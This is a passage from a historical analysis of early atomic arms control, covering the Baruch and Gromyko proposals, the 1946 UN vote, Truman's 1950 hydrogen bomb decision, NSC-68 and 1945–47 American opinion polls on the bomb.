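Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a draft treaty that reversed the order. Governments would first forbid the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information and another would see that governments kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

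Gromyko presented the bomb itself as the threat and called violation of the treaty a "crime against humanity". But his government had no bombs to destroy, and it would have policed its own compliance. The consultants had already explained in March why a ban that rested on each government's word would collapse under suspicion. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians do not think Moscow expected Washington to accept. The Soviet government wanted the propaganda, and perhaps a chance to learn more about the American program.

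### What could each side still do if the other walked out?

The two governments never set a timetable, so the table lists the steps in the order each side proposed. The American steps come from the consultants' account of the transition, with Baruch's additions.

| Stage | The United States has given up | The Soviet Union has given up | If Moscow walked out, Washington could | If Washington walked out, Moscow could |
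|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American 1:** talks and treaty | Some theoretical knowledge | Nothing physical | Go on making bombs | Go on with its own program, perhaps a little faster |
| **American 2:** survey and control of ore | Control of its uranium, and its knowledge of how to find and refine it | The secrecy of its territory, and the right to mine for itself | Go on making bombs, knowing where the Soviet ore was | Take back its mines, after a delay and with its resources exposed |
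| **American 3:** the Authority takes over plants and builds new ones | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the know-how of production | The right to own such plants | Seize the plants on its soil and keep any bombs it still had | Seize the plants on its soil and begin production, with no bombs in hand |
| **American 4:** the Authority takes over weapons work | Its bombs and the Los Alamos laboratory | The right to do weapons research | Seize local plants and rebuild with experienced staff | Seize local plants and build with less experience |
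| **Soviet 1:** ban takes effect | The right to make or use bombs | The same right, but no bombs | Resume production | Resume its program, if it had stopped |
| **Soviet 2:** destruction within three months | Every bomb | Nothing | Rebuild, using plants it still owned | Build in secret, for a while with no American bombs to fear |
| **Soviet 3:** exchange of information and supervision | Scientific secrets | Whatever access it agreed to, with a veto on sanctions | Rebuild, but against a better-informed rival | Build with what it had learned |

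The second stage of the American plan would have been the worst for Moscow. Foreign geologists would have surveyed the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs, and their maps of mines and plants could also have served as target lists. Moscow could not have undone that disclosure, even if it later took back the mines. Acheson's committee asked Americans for much less trust at the start. It estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to one year out of five, and it held back the details of the bomb until the last stage.

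The Soviet sequence was less ruinous for the United States than Washington made it sound. The Americans still had few bombs, and Gromyko asked them to destroy the bombs but not the factories, so they could probably have replaced the bombs before the Soviet Union finished its first. But they would have had no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was working on one. They would also have given up more than the small number of bombs suggests. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, points out that the United States had hastily sent its soldiers home and was trying to use the bomb as a substitute for a large army.

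The United States, then, proposed that the Soviet Union first give up its main advantage, secrecy, while the Soviet Union proposed that the United States first give up its own, the bomb.

### The vote

The commission made more progress that autumn than the opening proposals suggested. Its scientific committee confirmed the special role of uranium and thorium. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that a control body could do its daily work without a veto. But on December 5 Baruch began pressing for a decision before the end of the year, when Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands would leave the commission. On December 16 the Soviet delegate cabled Baruch's text home (Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*), and the next day he withdrew from the discussions, saying he needed more time to study it.

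The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the Baruch Plan on December 30, 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the result home that evening, and Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, timed the vote at 3:27 p.m. The *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1947) has the same date. Some later accounts give the wrong place or date. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, dates it to December 31, and Wu dates the commission's report to December 31, 1947, a year late.

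The mistakes are easy to explain. The commission sent its report to the Council under a covering letter dated a day later, the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter from the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission to the President* (1947). The two bodies also had nearly the same members, since the commission consisted of every state on the Security Council plus Canada, according to *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. The Council had the report on its agenda on February 14, 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947), but it settled nothing and sent the problem back to the commission in March.

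Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan and wrote that the veto over punishments was the only major point still in dispute. But according to the Australians' cable, Gromyko also objected that the control system lay outside the Security Council and that the ban on weapons did not come first, so the two sides were as far apart on the order of steps as they had been in June. Baruch had won over every government except the Soviet Union, whose consent he needed, and its ally Poland. The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

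Judged by what they had given up, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had accepted the bomb as the threat. Both had described it that way in official proposals, but neither had surrendered any bombs, nuclear plants or uranium mines.

### Why did the talks fail?

The negotiations may have failed partly because some American officials did not mean them to succeed. Baruch came to believe that, because the United States had the bomb and others did not, "America can get what it wants if she insists on it" (quoted in Williams). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. At least one historian thinks Baruch wrote the plan as propaganda from the start. That charge is harder to sustain against the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that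 the report was meant as a workable scheme, and it offered the Soviet Union more than propaganda required. American bad faith also doesn't explain the whole failure, because Moscow might have rejected a more generous plan too.

Williams puts more weight on Stalin, who would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might lock in the American lead even for a short time. The timing supports Williams, since the Soviet Union started up its first reactor on December 25, 1946, five days before the vote. A government so far along had little reason to hand its mines to an international body where it had few friends. Summerscales reports, however, that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and rejected only Baruch's version outright. The earlier report did not threaten punishment that no country could veto, but it too would have sent foreign staff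 into Soviet mines, so the officials' interest does not show that they would have accepted it.

The order of the stages could have defeated the talks even if both sides had negotiated in good faith. The Americans could have refused to destroy their bombs before inspecting the Soviet Union, and the Soviets could have refused to open their country while the bombs remained. General mistrust made this harder to solve, especially after the spy affair and Kennan's Long Telegram from Moscow, both in February 1946. But mistrust alone explains little, because these governments had fought a war together and agreed on the United Nations Charter while already suspicious of each other. Atomic control needed far more trust than those arrangements, because a single hidden breach might decide a war.

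Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that the bomb pushed the United States and the Soviet Union apart, although scientists had expected the common danger to bring them together. In their view, Stalin was certain that the Americans meant to use the bomb against him and would do anything to get his own. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that it would ruin him politically, especially once the public learned of the Soviet spies. Both governments also saw that only total cooperation on the bomb would protect anyone, and hardly any two countries were less ready for that.

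Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, so removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They point to the gap between American and Soviet expectations, conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. Their judgment seems right for the negotiations of June to December 1946. If Baruch had dropped his demand about the veto, the argument over what came first would have remained, and if the two sides had settled that, Stalin would still have had to admit the surveyors. It is less secure for the period before June, because the causes were not independent of one another and some, such as the spy affair, were only months old.

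### Could an earlier approach have worked?

The argument that a chance was missed is strongest for the autumn of 1945. In September Stimson, about to retire, urged Truman to approach Moscow directly rather than through a conference of many nations, and to offer to halt American work on the bomb if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. In December Byrnes took to Moscow a State Department plan for control in stages that, unlike Baruch's, allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Both sides could then have made concessions at the same time, so neither would have had to make the first large one alone. Byrnes had earlier hoped to use the bomb to put pressure on the Soviet Union, but he changed his mind when he found that it was not helping him in negotiations. At the Moscow meeting, Stalin agreed to create the United Nations commission.

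Oppenheimer's criticism in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948 supports part of this case. He considered Soviet refusal essential to any true explanation of the failure, but he also blamed his own government for relying on United Nations forums that had no real power instead of dealing with Soviet leaders at the highest level. Wu likewise faults American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed from it.

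However, Stalin had already sped up the Soviet bomb program before either approach. He could agree to a commission without giving anything up, and he never had to say how many inspectors he would admit. American politicians might not have gone along either. Before Byrnes left for Moscow, leading senators protested that he was ready to share information before any safeguards were in place.

An earlier and more direct offer would have had a better chance than Baruch's, if only because it would have come before the spy affair and without the demand over the veto. It might have produced something smaller than the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, such as a pause in bomb-making or an exchange of scientific visits. It is much less likely that it would have put Soviet uranium under an international authority, because Stalin would still have had to let foreigners run mines in his country, however early the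 offer came.

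## How did fear of the Soviet Union come to outrank fear of the bomb by 1950?

Many officials in Washington considered the Soviet Union a greater threat than the bomb before Baruch presented his plan, and the failure of the talks confirmed their belief. By January 1950 this view was firmly enough established that Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the government's senior scientific advisers, who had written that the weapon endangered mankind. Most people who made this shift still feared the bomb, but when the two fears called for different policies, they acted on their fear of the Soviet Union.

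### The news of early 1946

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers showing that Soviet agents were collecting atomic information in Canada. The Canadian prime minister told Truman within the month. Truman still joined Britain and Canada on November 15 in the Three Nation Agreed Declaration, which Wu describes as laying a foundation for international action on atomic energy. The three governments knew about the spies for months without giving up on international control. The politics changed only in February 1946, when a radio columnist broke the story, Canada announced the first detentions, and the spying became a public argument against sharing anything.

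The spy ring had obtained little about the bomb. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at a Montreal laboratory, had passed on reports and tiny samples of uranium. But the affair damaged the scientists' claim that there was no lasting secret to protect, since readers could reasonably ask why Moscow was then trying to steal one.

In his Long Telegram, sent on February 22, Kennan traced Soviet behavior to the insecurity of Russia's rulers, who feared what would happen if their people learned the truth about the outside world (Kennan, 1946, *Excerpts from Telegraphic Message from Moscow of February 22, 1946*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram* quotes his conclusion that Soviet power was "impervious to logic of reason" and "highly sensitive to logic of force". If he was right, a plan that sent foreign inspectors across the Soviet Union would threaten its rulers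 where they felt most insecure, and argument would not persuade them to accept it.

Kennan thought the Soviet Union was still much the weaker side and would usually retreat when it met strong resistance, and he had not asked for a larger atomic arsenal. According to a United States Institute of Peace study, he considered the threat political and ideological rather than military. But officials could adopt his account of Soviet hostility without his remedy, as Clifford largely did in his report that September.

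Events in March seemed to support Kennan's view. The Soviet Union kept troops in northern Iran past March 2, the deadline it had agreed to, and withdrew them that spring after the United States backed Iran's complaint at the United Nations. On March 5 Churchill, by then out of office, gave his "iron curtain" speech at Fulton, Missouri, with Truman on the platform. He also said in it that it would be "criminal madness" to release knowledge of the bomb into a divided world, and that nobody in any country had slept less well because that knowledge was largely in American hands. Churchill was judging the weapon by who held it, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal committee, then finishing its report, acknowledged that other countries might fear the United States.

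### How secrecy decided arguments

During the war, Groves let people on the Manhattan Project know only what their own work required, and he kept much of this system afterward. The main exception was the Smyth Report of August 1945, a public account of the science by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report also set the limit on what project scientists could safely discuss, so they could explain fission to an audience but could not give the evidence that would have settled most policy disputes.

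That restriction did not apply to Groves. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) prepared guidance on the military implications of the new UN commission, their planners consulted Groves's organization first. Groves, who thought American safety depended on keeping the lead, therefore helped shape the military's advice on a proposal to give it up.

Secrecy also misled people who feared the Soviet Union. Officials who relied on the bomb to offset the Red Army did not always know how few there were. In April 1947 Lilienthal, by then chairman of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman how small the usable stock was, and the president was visibly shaken. Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly left the government less prepared for the Soviet test than the scientists' forecast would have.

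The Atomic Energy Act created a category of "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons or the material for them, whether or not an official had classified it. A person who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could be executed.

By 1949 members of Congress opposed sharing atomic secrets even with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. In July Truman met secretly with congressional leaders to discuss giving the two countries a larger atomic role. Fleming reports in *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* that members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for Congress, soon began publicly attacking any such sharing. If the government could hardly discuss atomic secrets with Britain, it had little chance of winning consent for an international authority that included the Soviet Union.

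Zaidi and Dafoe draw the general lesson that the public can push governments toward cooperation but is also poorly informed and can be manipulated. The early atomic years support both points. Public pressure helped put international control on Truman's agenda, but because the government controlled access to the facts, the public then struggled to judge whether it was still worth pursuing.

### The attack on Condon and other loyalty cases

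Edward Condon, a physicist and director of the National Bureau of Standards, had advised McMahon's Senate committee during the fight for civilian control. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The subcommittee based the charge mainly on his acquaintances and produced no evidence that he had passed on a secret. Scientists protested, the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer, and Truman appeared with him at a scientific meeting in September. The accusations continued until Condon left the government in 1951.

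Lilienthal faced a similar campaign. Senators questioned his loyalty for weeks before confirming him as chairman in 1947, and in 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused him of "incredible mismanagement". The Federation of American Scientists reported in its October newsletter that a draft by the Joint Committee's majority cleared Lilienthal and his commission of most of the charges, and that several Republican members publicly called it a whitewash. Lilienthal had therefore spent much of the year defending himself before he entered the hydrogen bomb debate.

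Even a failed accusation could discourage others. Truman's loyalty program of March 1947 covered all federal employees, and anyone who needed access to restricted data had to pass an FBI investigation. A young physicist who wanted a career in the field had good reason to avoid petitions and political meetings. The historian Jessica Wang argues in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* that scientists moved from public campaigning to quiet work with officials, which left the movement with a much weaker public voice.

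The loyalty cases can explain only part of this shift, because the control talks had deadlocked and Truman's government had adopted a hard line toward Moscow before the Condon report. The cases better explain why the scientists could not rebuild their movement when the hydrogen bomb gave them a new reason to.

The most famous case came too late to affect the decision. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Lewis Strauss, withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The hearing board found him loyal but still voted two to one against him. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) describes how Strauss arranged for the FBI to tap the telephone of Oppenheimer's lawyer, and how the lawyer's confidential conversations reached the prosecutor. The hearing treated policy advice from five years earlier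 as evidence about Oppenheimer's reliability, and other advisers could see the risk of giving such advice again. The government formally vacated the 1954 decision in 2022.

### Advocates who changed their minds

Some of the best-known supporters of international control gave up on it without pressure from investigators. Early in 1947 Oppenheimer advised Frederick Osborn, who had taken over the American side of the UN talks, to leave them. He had concluded that the Soviet government would not open its country. He also feared that long negotiations would draw the United States into an agreement without proper inspection, which he considered worse than no agreement. In January 1948 he wrote in *International Control of Atomic Energy* of the "frustrations and sorrows" of the negotiations.

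This change of mind was consistent with his earlier case for common control, which depended on openness. Once he decided that Stalin would refuse openness, he had no reason to continue the talks, even if he still believed everything he had said about the bomb.

In September 1945 Stimson told Truman that the way to make a man trustworthy was to trust him. Two years later, in *Foreign Affairs*, he qualified this, writing that it did not always work with a man determined to make you his dupe. Acheson, whose committee had produced the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, was by 1949 the secretary of state responsible for NATO.

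Kennan moved the other way. In a dispatch of September 1945, he had warned that Soviet leaders would not hesitate to use atomic power against the United States if they thought it would help them. By the end of 1949, he was more worried about what reliance on the bomb was doing to American policy. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), he warned on November 3 that "our whole policy" might become tied to the atom bomb. Kennan trusted Stalin no more than before, which suggests that a low opinion of the Soviet government did not automatically lead to support for more weapons.

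### The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced on September 23, 1949, that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device. Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed to his colleagues that the United States respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In this weapon, a fission bomb would heat and compress deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Los Alamos scientists had studied the idea since the war without finding a workable design.

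The commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which met on October 29 and 30. In the first part of its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended studying how to expand production of bomb material and urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The members did not oppose atomic weapons as such, but none of the eight present would endorse a high-priority program for the Super.

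The committee gave both technical and moral reasons. Only a full test could show whether a given design worked, though the members put the chance of success within five years at better than even. If the bomb did work, its explosive power would have no natural limit, because builders could keep adding cheap deuterium. The members expected an explosion some hundreds of times larger than those of existing bombs, with damage over hundreds of square miles. They wrote that, because few military targets were that big, using the weapon would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further.

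Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex stating that the "extreme dangers to mankind inherent in the proposal wholly outweigh any military advantage". They wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never producing the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and its existence "a danger to humanity as a whole". They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge against developing it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a foreign test.

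These annexes are among the clearest statements written inside the American government that the bomb itself was the threat, yet both relied on deterrence. The majority said that if the Soviet Union built and used a Super, reprisal with the American "large stock of atomic bombs" would be about as effective as reprisal with a Super. Fermi and Rabi said much the same. The members were asking Truman to limit how destructive American weapons became, while keeping and enlarging the arsenal he had.

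On November 9, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman the commissioners' divided views in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*. He objected to the Super mostly on strategic grounds. He wrote that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap solution to their security problems, and that the Super would start "another costly cycle of misconception and illusion". Smyth, now a commissioner, pointed out that Truman could more easily reverse a decision not to build it than a decision to build it.

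### The replies

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, answered the scientists' central claim by arguing that the danger of the weapon lay not in "its physical nature but in human behavior". He expected no moral restraint from "a government of atheists", so he thought that if the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily end up as its only owner. The commission had told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss reported that later studies put the number in the many hundreds.

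According to Time's *The Atom*, Strauss at first stood alone on the commission and had serious doubts about his position. He had more allies outside it. On November 23, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that Soviet possession of the weapon "would be intolerable" if the United States did not have it too. They considered the weapon a possible deterrent and a powerful addition to American options in war, and wrote that these advantages "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections. The advisory committee had used almost the same language for the opposite conclusion, and neither body explained how it had weighed the two sides.

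Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had been the leading scientific advocate of the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, since the war. That autumn he lobbied colleagues and members of Congress, arguing that the Soviet Union would pursue the weapon whatever Americans did. Although he had tried to influence the decision himself, he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the following March that a scientist's job was to find out how the laws of nature worked, and that others should decide whether to build or use a hydrogen bomb. He was rejecting the special authority that scientists had claimed since 1945.

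Senator McMahon, who had championed civilian control in 1946, gave the fullest reply to the scientists in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He accused them of inconsistency, asking why they singled out the Super if it could do no more than existing bombs, and how they could doubt its military value if it belonged to a new order of destruction. He calculated that it would take 143 fission bombs to cover the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones, and he compared the death tolls of Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima.

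The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because a vastly more destructive weapon can still add little to deterrence if the enemy has few targets large enough to need it. McMahon conceded that only two or three Soviet cities were that large. He was more convincing about timing. An attacker with Supers could use them on cities and save its fission bombs for airfields, and might then destroy much of the other side's retaliatory force. The advisory committee had simply assumed that the American stockpile would still be available after an attack.

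McMahon shared the scientists' horror, but he wanted to use fear of the hydrogen bomb against the Soviet government while the United States built it. He agreed that arms races lead to war, and urged Truman to tell the United Nations what the bomb could do, so that world opinion would press Moscow to accept international control. In February 1950 he proposed a $50 billion worldwide aid program as part of a bargain for peace and control. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) published a staff study he had ordered on the hydrogen bomb and international control.

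The advice to Truman was more varied than a simple yes or no:

| Adviser | Build the Super? | Approach to Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, six members | Never | Set an example, without conditions |
| Fermi and Rabi | No, if others pledge the same | Invite all countries to join a pledge |
| Lilienthal and Pike | Not now | Announce the decision publicly |
| Smyth | Not now, with an early review if talks fail | Offer new talks on control |
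| Gordon Dean | Yes, if talks fail | Talk secretly first |
| Strauss | Yes, at the highest priority | Joined Dean's proposal on November 9, but left it out of his own letter on November 25 |
| McMahon | Yes, as fast as possible | Offer to give it up for enforceable control |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out whether it works | None, and keep the work secret |
| Acheson, on November 3 | After a pause of 18 to 24 months | Seek a joint pause, but pause alone if necessary |

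### Truman's decision

Acheson's idea of a pause got no further. At the November 3 meeting everyone had agreed to assume that the Soviet Union was working on the weapon too. Paul Nitze, Kennan's deputy, wanted the burden of proof to fall on anyone who denied that the weapon would bring power. Acheson later recalled listening to Oppenheimer and wondering how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

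Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. He met with them for about seven minutes on January 31, 1950. According to those present, Lilienthal had begun to explain his objections when Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice.

The advisory committee had already answered Truman's question. Its members accepted that the Soviet Union might build a Super but argued that the United States would be safe enough without one. Truman's question implied that the United States must have whatever the Soviet Union could build. This made the Soviet threat the standard for judging the weapon and left out the danger to mankind.

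Truman also faced domestic pressure to approve work on the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners had warned him in November that McMahon's committee was about to act, and a senator had already mentioned the secret project on television. If Truman had refused and the Soviet Union had then tested a hydrogen bomb, his opponents would have held him responsible.

In *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) directed Lilienthal to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, and said he would announce publicly that the work would continue. This was less than the crash program McMahon wanted. But Truman also asked that no further official information be released, and the public debate that both the advisory committee and McMahon had called for did not take place before the decision. Herbert York, who later directed the Livermore weapons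 laboratory, describes the argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* as brief, intense and highly secret. The scientists had won much of their influence in 1945 by speaking to the public, but on the hydrogen bomb they could address only a few officials, most of whom judged weapons by comparison with Soviet ones.

British police arrested Fuchs two days after the decision, so his exposure cannot explain it. His exposure did add to the pressure before March, when Truman approved preparations to produce the weapon in quantity.

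Two later judgments address whether he could safely have waited. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and continued its own program. This counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example. York argued that waiting would still have carried little risk, because the United States could have built very large fission bombs in the meantime and caught up quickly after a Soviet test. If both were right, restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet program, but the United States could still have defended itself.

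### Kennan's memorandum and NSC-68

On January 20, eleven days before Truman's decision, Kennan had finished a memorandum on international control. He asked the government to settle whether it meant to fight with atomic weapons or to keep them only to deter their use against the United States and its allies. He favored the second course, with a commitment not to use them first. He did not think such weapons could serve a sensible political purpose, because a country that wants to change how an enemy lives cannot do so by destroying him. He wanted another attempt at international control before the United States committed itself to the Super.

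His scheme drew on a proposal that Arthur Squires and Cuthbert Daniel had published in the *Bulletin* in 1947. Large reactors everywhere would be shut down for a time, so that operating one would break the agreement. This was a version of the consultants' "red light" that didn't require an international body to own plants on Soviet soil, though Moscow would still have had to admit inspectors.

Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs (Hickerson)*, attacked a draft of Kennan's paper. He thought it assumed throughout that using the atomic bomb was morally wrong. He believed the way to prevent atomic war was to prevent war between the countries that had the bomb. He wanted large cuts in the Soviet army before the United States gave up its chief offensive weapon, and he assumed that a wide American lead could last indefinitely. He also defended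 the existing UN plan, which the Soviet Union had rejected for three years, and recommended resting on it. The draft had called that plan "a good position to rest on" for a government that did not really want international control.

Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as head of policy planning at the start of the year, led the broader review that Truman ordered when he made the hydrogen bomb decision. The resulting report, *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (Nitze, 1950), better known as NSC-68, went to Truman in April. Acheson later said that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of the government, an unusually frank description of a securitizing claim and its audience.

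The opening of *NSC 68* describes a Soviet Union with "a new fanatic faith", bent on imposing its authority on the rest of the world. It also says that every individual faces "the ever-present possibility of annihilation", but only if the conflict with the Soviet Union becomes total war. The document thus treats the danger to humanity as a consequence of Soviet ambition, so the way to reduce it is to contain the Soviet Union.

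Nitze had misgivings about atomic weapons. A later section of *NSC 68* warns that once the Soviet Union could cripple American forces by surprise, two large arsenals might be "an incitement to war". The Franck committee had feared much the same in 1945. Nitze concluded that the United States would be better off in the long run if every country gave up atomic weapons, but he saw no prospect of effective control until American pressure had forced a drastic change in Soviet policy. Until then, he recommended more atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs if they proved possible, and much larger conventional forces. He rejected a promise not to use atomic weapons first because Moscow would see it as weakness and the allies would see it as abandonment.

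Kennan and Nitze both wanted stronger conventional forces and disliked depending on the bomb, but they disagreed about what had to come first. Kennan thought that building the Super without leaving Moscow a way out would prevent any settlement, while Nitze thought a settlement had to wait until the Soviet Union changed. Nitze's condition made international control nearly unattainable, since the Soviet Union would need a different kind of government before there could be an agreement. According to American Heritage, their argument lasted some forty years, and in *The Illusion of Nuclear Security*, Kennan (1981) was still criticizing the refusal to rule out first use.

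### Would Soviet conduct have produced the result anyway?

The case for persuasion rests on moments when the facts stayed the same and only what people heard about them changed. The spy affair is the best example. The Soviet test is a weaker one because it was a new fact, though people still disagreed about how to respond. Smyth thought it called for a new approach to control, while Strauss thought it called for a larger bomb. In both cases people had to interpret what the Soviet Union had done, and by 1949 those with the most access to Truman mostly interpreted it as Strauss did.

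The timing of NSC-68's approval also suggests that events mattered more than arguments. Truman had the document from April 1950 but worried about its cost. The chapter “NSC-68” in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, records that Truman signed off on it only after North Korea invaded the South in June. The text was no more persuasive in September than in April, but Communist armies had crossed a border, and Americans took Stalin to be behind them. Congress then raised taxes, extended conscription and more than tripled the planned military budget. On this reference's scale, the Soviet-threat framing had already reached the fourth degree with the NATO guarantee in 1949, but Korea greatly increased what the government would spend to counter that threat.

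The earlier crises also did much to raise fear of the Soviet Union above fear of the bomb. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty* (1997) attributes the militarization of American policy to the Berlin blockade, the Soviet bomb, the communist victory in China, the formation of NATO and the Korean War. Better publicity for the scientists would not have prevented most of these events, and any administration would probably have treated the Soviet Union as a serious threat by 1949. Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson's plan for atomic control had succeeded. That seems too hopeful, because the two governments also disagreed over Germany and Eastern Europe, and an atomic authority would not have settled those disputes.

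Soviet conduct explains less well why fear of the bomb stopped shaping policy. Kennan, Smyth and the advisory committee all knew about Berlin and the Soviet test, and they still thought the hydrogen bomb dangerous enough to justify restraint or another approach to Moscow. Truman could have ordered research on the weapon while trying the secret talks Dean proposed. Soviet actions had not ruled out doing both, and even Strauss had briefly recommended it.

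## Which did the American public fear more?

Most Americans feared both the bomb and the Soviet Union, and pollsters rarely made them choose. The best evidence of which fear was stronger comes from questions about policy, such as whether to share atomic knowledge, stop making bombs or sign a treaty, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. People tended to answer as if the Soviet Union were the main danger when a question mentioned giving something up to other countries, but many treated the bomb as the main danger when a question proposed a rule that would bind every country.

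### The first polls

*The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) printed the wording and results of national surveys released in the last three months of 1945. The American surveys came from Gallup, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) and *Fortune* magazine.

| Released in 1945 | Pollster | Question, in brief | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | Gallup | What is the country's most important problem in the next year? | Jobs 42%, strikes 32%, controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
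| October 27 | Gallup | Should the UN Security Council control the secret of making atomic bombs, or should the United States keep it? | Security Council 17%, keep it 71% |
| October 27 | Gallup | Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop bombs? | Can keep it 22%, others will develop bombs 65% |
| November 24 | NORC | Should the country rely more on making better bombs, or on a world organization that stops anyone from using them? | Better bombs 43%, world organization 48% |
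| November 30 | *Fortune* | Has the bomb changed the chances of a future war? | Decreased them 47%, increased them 16% |
| December 1 | Gallup | Do you wish the bomb had never been discovered? | Wish it had not 34%, glad it was 52% |
| December 8 | NORC | How much danger is there of atomic bombs being used against the United States within 25 years? | Real danger 59%, slight 24%, none 10% |

Many people, then, were glad to have a weapon that they thought might one day be used against them. These views are consistent if they feared the bomb mainly in someone else's hands. When *Fortune* asked which country would develop it next, 40 percent of respondents named Russia. To accept the bomb-as-threat framing, Americans also had to see their own bombs as part of the danger.

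Zaidi and Dafoe report that in September 1945 about 70 percent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 percent expected other countries to build one soon. Gallup's October figure for that expectation was only 65 percent, probably because the question was worded differently. In the *Fortune* poll, 77 percent estimated how long another country would need, and fewer than 5 percent said none would ever succeed. Whichever figure is closest, most Americans wanted to keep the secret even though they expected other countries to build the bomb anyway. That position is defensible, since someone who thinks a rival will have the bomb in five years may still not want to help it get one in three.

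### How the wording decided the answer

Gallup and NORC both asked whether Americans would trust an international body with their safety, Gallup in a question about the Security Council and NORC in one about a world organization. Only 17 percent chose the international body in the Gallup poll, against 48 percent in the NORC poll. Gallup asked people to hand over a "secret" and mentioned nothing they would get in return, which brought out the fear of rivals. NORC began with the country's defense and described an organization that would prevent every country, "including our own", from using atomic bombs, so its wording brought out the fear of the weapon instead.

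Different organizations ran the two surveys about a month apart, so they were not a controlled experiment. But opinion was moving far too slowly to explain a 31-point gap. Gallup had also asked its question in September, and support for the Security Council had risen by only three points since.

A third wording drew an even more favorable response. In an October poll that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, 67 percent wanted the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs as a weapon. Olmsted's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* likewise reports that nearly 70 percent opposed any further use. Such a promise would have required little of Americans, since the question did not mention inspectors, secrets or the bombs they already had.

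In *The Politics of Failure*, a dissertation based on more than 500 surveys, Graham (1989) found that the word "secret" affected people's answers more than nearly anything else in a question. People who liked the idea of negotiations or inspection turned against a plan once it involved sharing the secret. Wording also mattered when pollsters asked about giving up weapons. In November 1946 most people rejected a proposal to stop making bombs and destroy the existing ones, but in two surveys the next year, a slim majority supported stopping production as part of international control.

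### Distrust of Russia and hope for an agreement

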